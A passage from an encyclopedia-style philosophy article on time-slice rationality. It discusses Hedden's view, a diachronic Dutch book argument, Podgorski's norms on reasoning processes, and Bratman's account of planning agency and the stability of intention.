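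The main argument against the view is that people who ignore their earlier attitudes can suffer a certain loss. Suppose someone gives an event $E$ a probability of 0.5, and gives a hypothesis $H$ a probability of 0.75 if $E$ occurs. After learning that $E$ has occurred, however, they will give $H$ only 0.65. A bookmaker offers them the first two bets below now, and the third only if $E$ occurs:

| Payoff in dollars | $E$ and $H$ | $E$ without $H$ | No $E$ |
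|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 25 | −75 | 0 |
| Second bet | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Third bet | −35 | 65 | Not offered |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The person considers every bet fair when the bookmaker offers it, so an extra cent is enough to make them accept. They end up about \$5 poorer whatever happens.

Hedden replies that this is a prisoner's dilemma between time slices. If $E$ occurs, each slice prefers to accept its bets whatever the other does, but each would rather both refused than both accepted. Two people in this position can harm each other without either being irrational. A critic who denies that the same holds for two slices of one person has to assume that the slices owe each other a kind of coordination that different people do not, and Hedden rejects that assumption. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue that rationality does not require dynamic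 consistency at all.

The reply shows that a predictable loss does not refute the time-slice view, but it gives no independent reason to accept that view. The case for the view therefore depends on the arguments from duplicates and from perspective.

### Reasoning takes time

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts that a person's attitudes at a moment should depend only on their mental state at that moment, but argues that this does not rule out norms that apply over time. Podgorski compares the inference that no such norms exist to Zeno's argument that a flying arrow never moves because it does not move at any single instant. Nobody can disobey the order "Don't move!" at an instant, but people can disobey it over an interval. Similarly, some norms may apply to processes such as reasoning.

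Podgorski supports this with a case about lightning. One woman gets some evidence and starts to reason from it, but halfway through, lightning makes her forget the evidence and stop. Elsewhere, lightning puts another woman's brain into the state of someone halfway through the same reasoning, and she completes it. Together, the two women go through the same sequence of mental states as a single person who reasons from start to finish. But only that single person forms a belief in response to the evidence, so assessing each moment separately leaves out something that matters to rationality.

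This also answers the argument from duplicates. The stages of a process are connected because earlier mental states cause later ones. Both duplicates have this connection to the original woman, so norms on processes can apply to them even if nobody knows which of them, if either, is the same person as her.

In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there may be norms for processes such as reasoning, provided they derive from more basic norms that apply at single moments. The remaining dispute is whether any norm over time is irreducible. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines such a norm as one that a person can break without breaking any norm that applies at a single moment.

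Changes of belief are a difficult test of this, because Hedden can explain what is wrong with many of them. A physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day, without new evidence, seems irrational. Hedden holds that a body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs, so the physicist must be wrong most of the time. Podgorski replies that this principle is controversial and helps only if a person's evidence stays the same while their beliefs fluctuate.

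Even if Hedden's principle is right about beliefs, it doesn't carry over easily to plans, since two plans can be equally good. A review of *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that anyone who wants a bachelor's degree has to choose a subject and keep to it for some time. A student who switched every month between two equally good subjects might not choose irrationally at any one moment, but would never graduate.

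### Planning agency

Michael Bratman's account of intention, which began with *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), starts from cases like the student's. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have too little time and information to work out afresh at every moment what would be best, and they need to coordinate their actions with each other and with their own later actions.
2. They manage by settling on partial plans in advance and filling in the details later.
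3. Plans can do this job only if people keep them consistent, look for the means to carry them out and do not reopen them without good reason.
4. Practical rationality therefore includes norms on how a person's intentions fit together over time.
5. When someone makes a plan, remembers it and carries it out, the plan connects what they do at different times. Connections of this kind help to make them one agent over that period.

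The last premise, from Bratman's later work, implies that the extended agent is partly a product of planning. Someone who makes and keeps few plans has less of this unity than someone who makes and keeps many.

*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that Hedden's theory lacks at least one norm of this kind, which requires people to fill in their partial plans. For example, someone may intend to visit a friend this summer without having chosen a date. On any day in June they can reasonably put off the choice, but if they put it off every day, the summer ends without a visit. The article also explores how a time-slice theory might account for this requirement.

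The most serious objection to Bratman's account is that intending to do something cannot by itself give a person a reason to do it. If it could, anyone could make a foolish act more rational simply by intending it. Strotz raised a similar objection to following old plans.

Bratman agrees that an intention is not an extra reason to be weighed against the others. In his 1987 account, the norm of stability applies to the habits that govern when people reconsider. Someone with sensible habits usually leaves a settled question alone, and so would never compare acting with waiting at step 2 of the task example. These habits are rational because people who have them do better in the long run than people who reconsider constantly.

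This reply does not help someone who has already reconsidered and sees that waiting is better by their present standards. For such cases, Bratman proposed a further condition in "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention" (1998). Roughly, it can be rational to stick to a plan if the person would later be glad they had and would regret giving in.

In the task example, someone who waits at step 2 faces a cost of 8 at step 3, while someone who has already done the task has nothing left to do. The person would therefore regret waiting, so the condition favours the plan from step 1. Resolute choice could not explain why that plan should take priority over a new resolution, made at step 2, to do the task at step 3. The condition offers an answer, because only the new resolution ends in regret.

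A defender of time slices can ask why the preferences of step 3 should have any authority at step 2. If the person at step 2 already cares about the regret, Hedden's theory can take that concern into account as part of their present mental state. If they do not care, the condition seems to impose another slice's preferences on them. Bratman answers that planning already involves caring about how one's plans turn out, and that a person who lacks this concern does not fully govern their life over time. Hedden's view implies that such a person makes no mistake by waiting. Dizikes reports in *Using reason, again and again* (2026) that Hedden still holds that rationality belongs to the time slice and not to the person who lasts through time.
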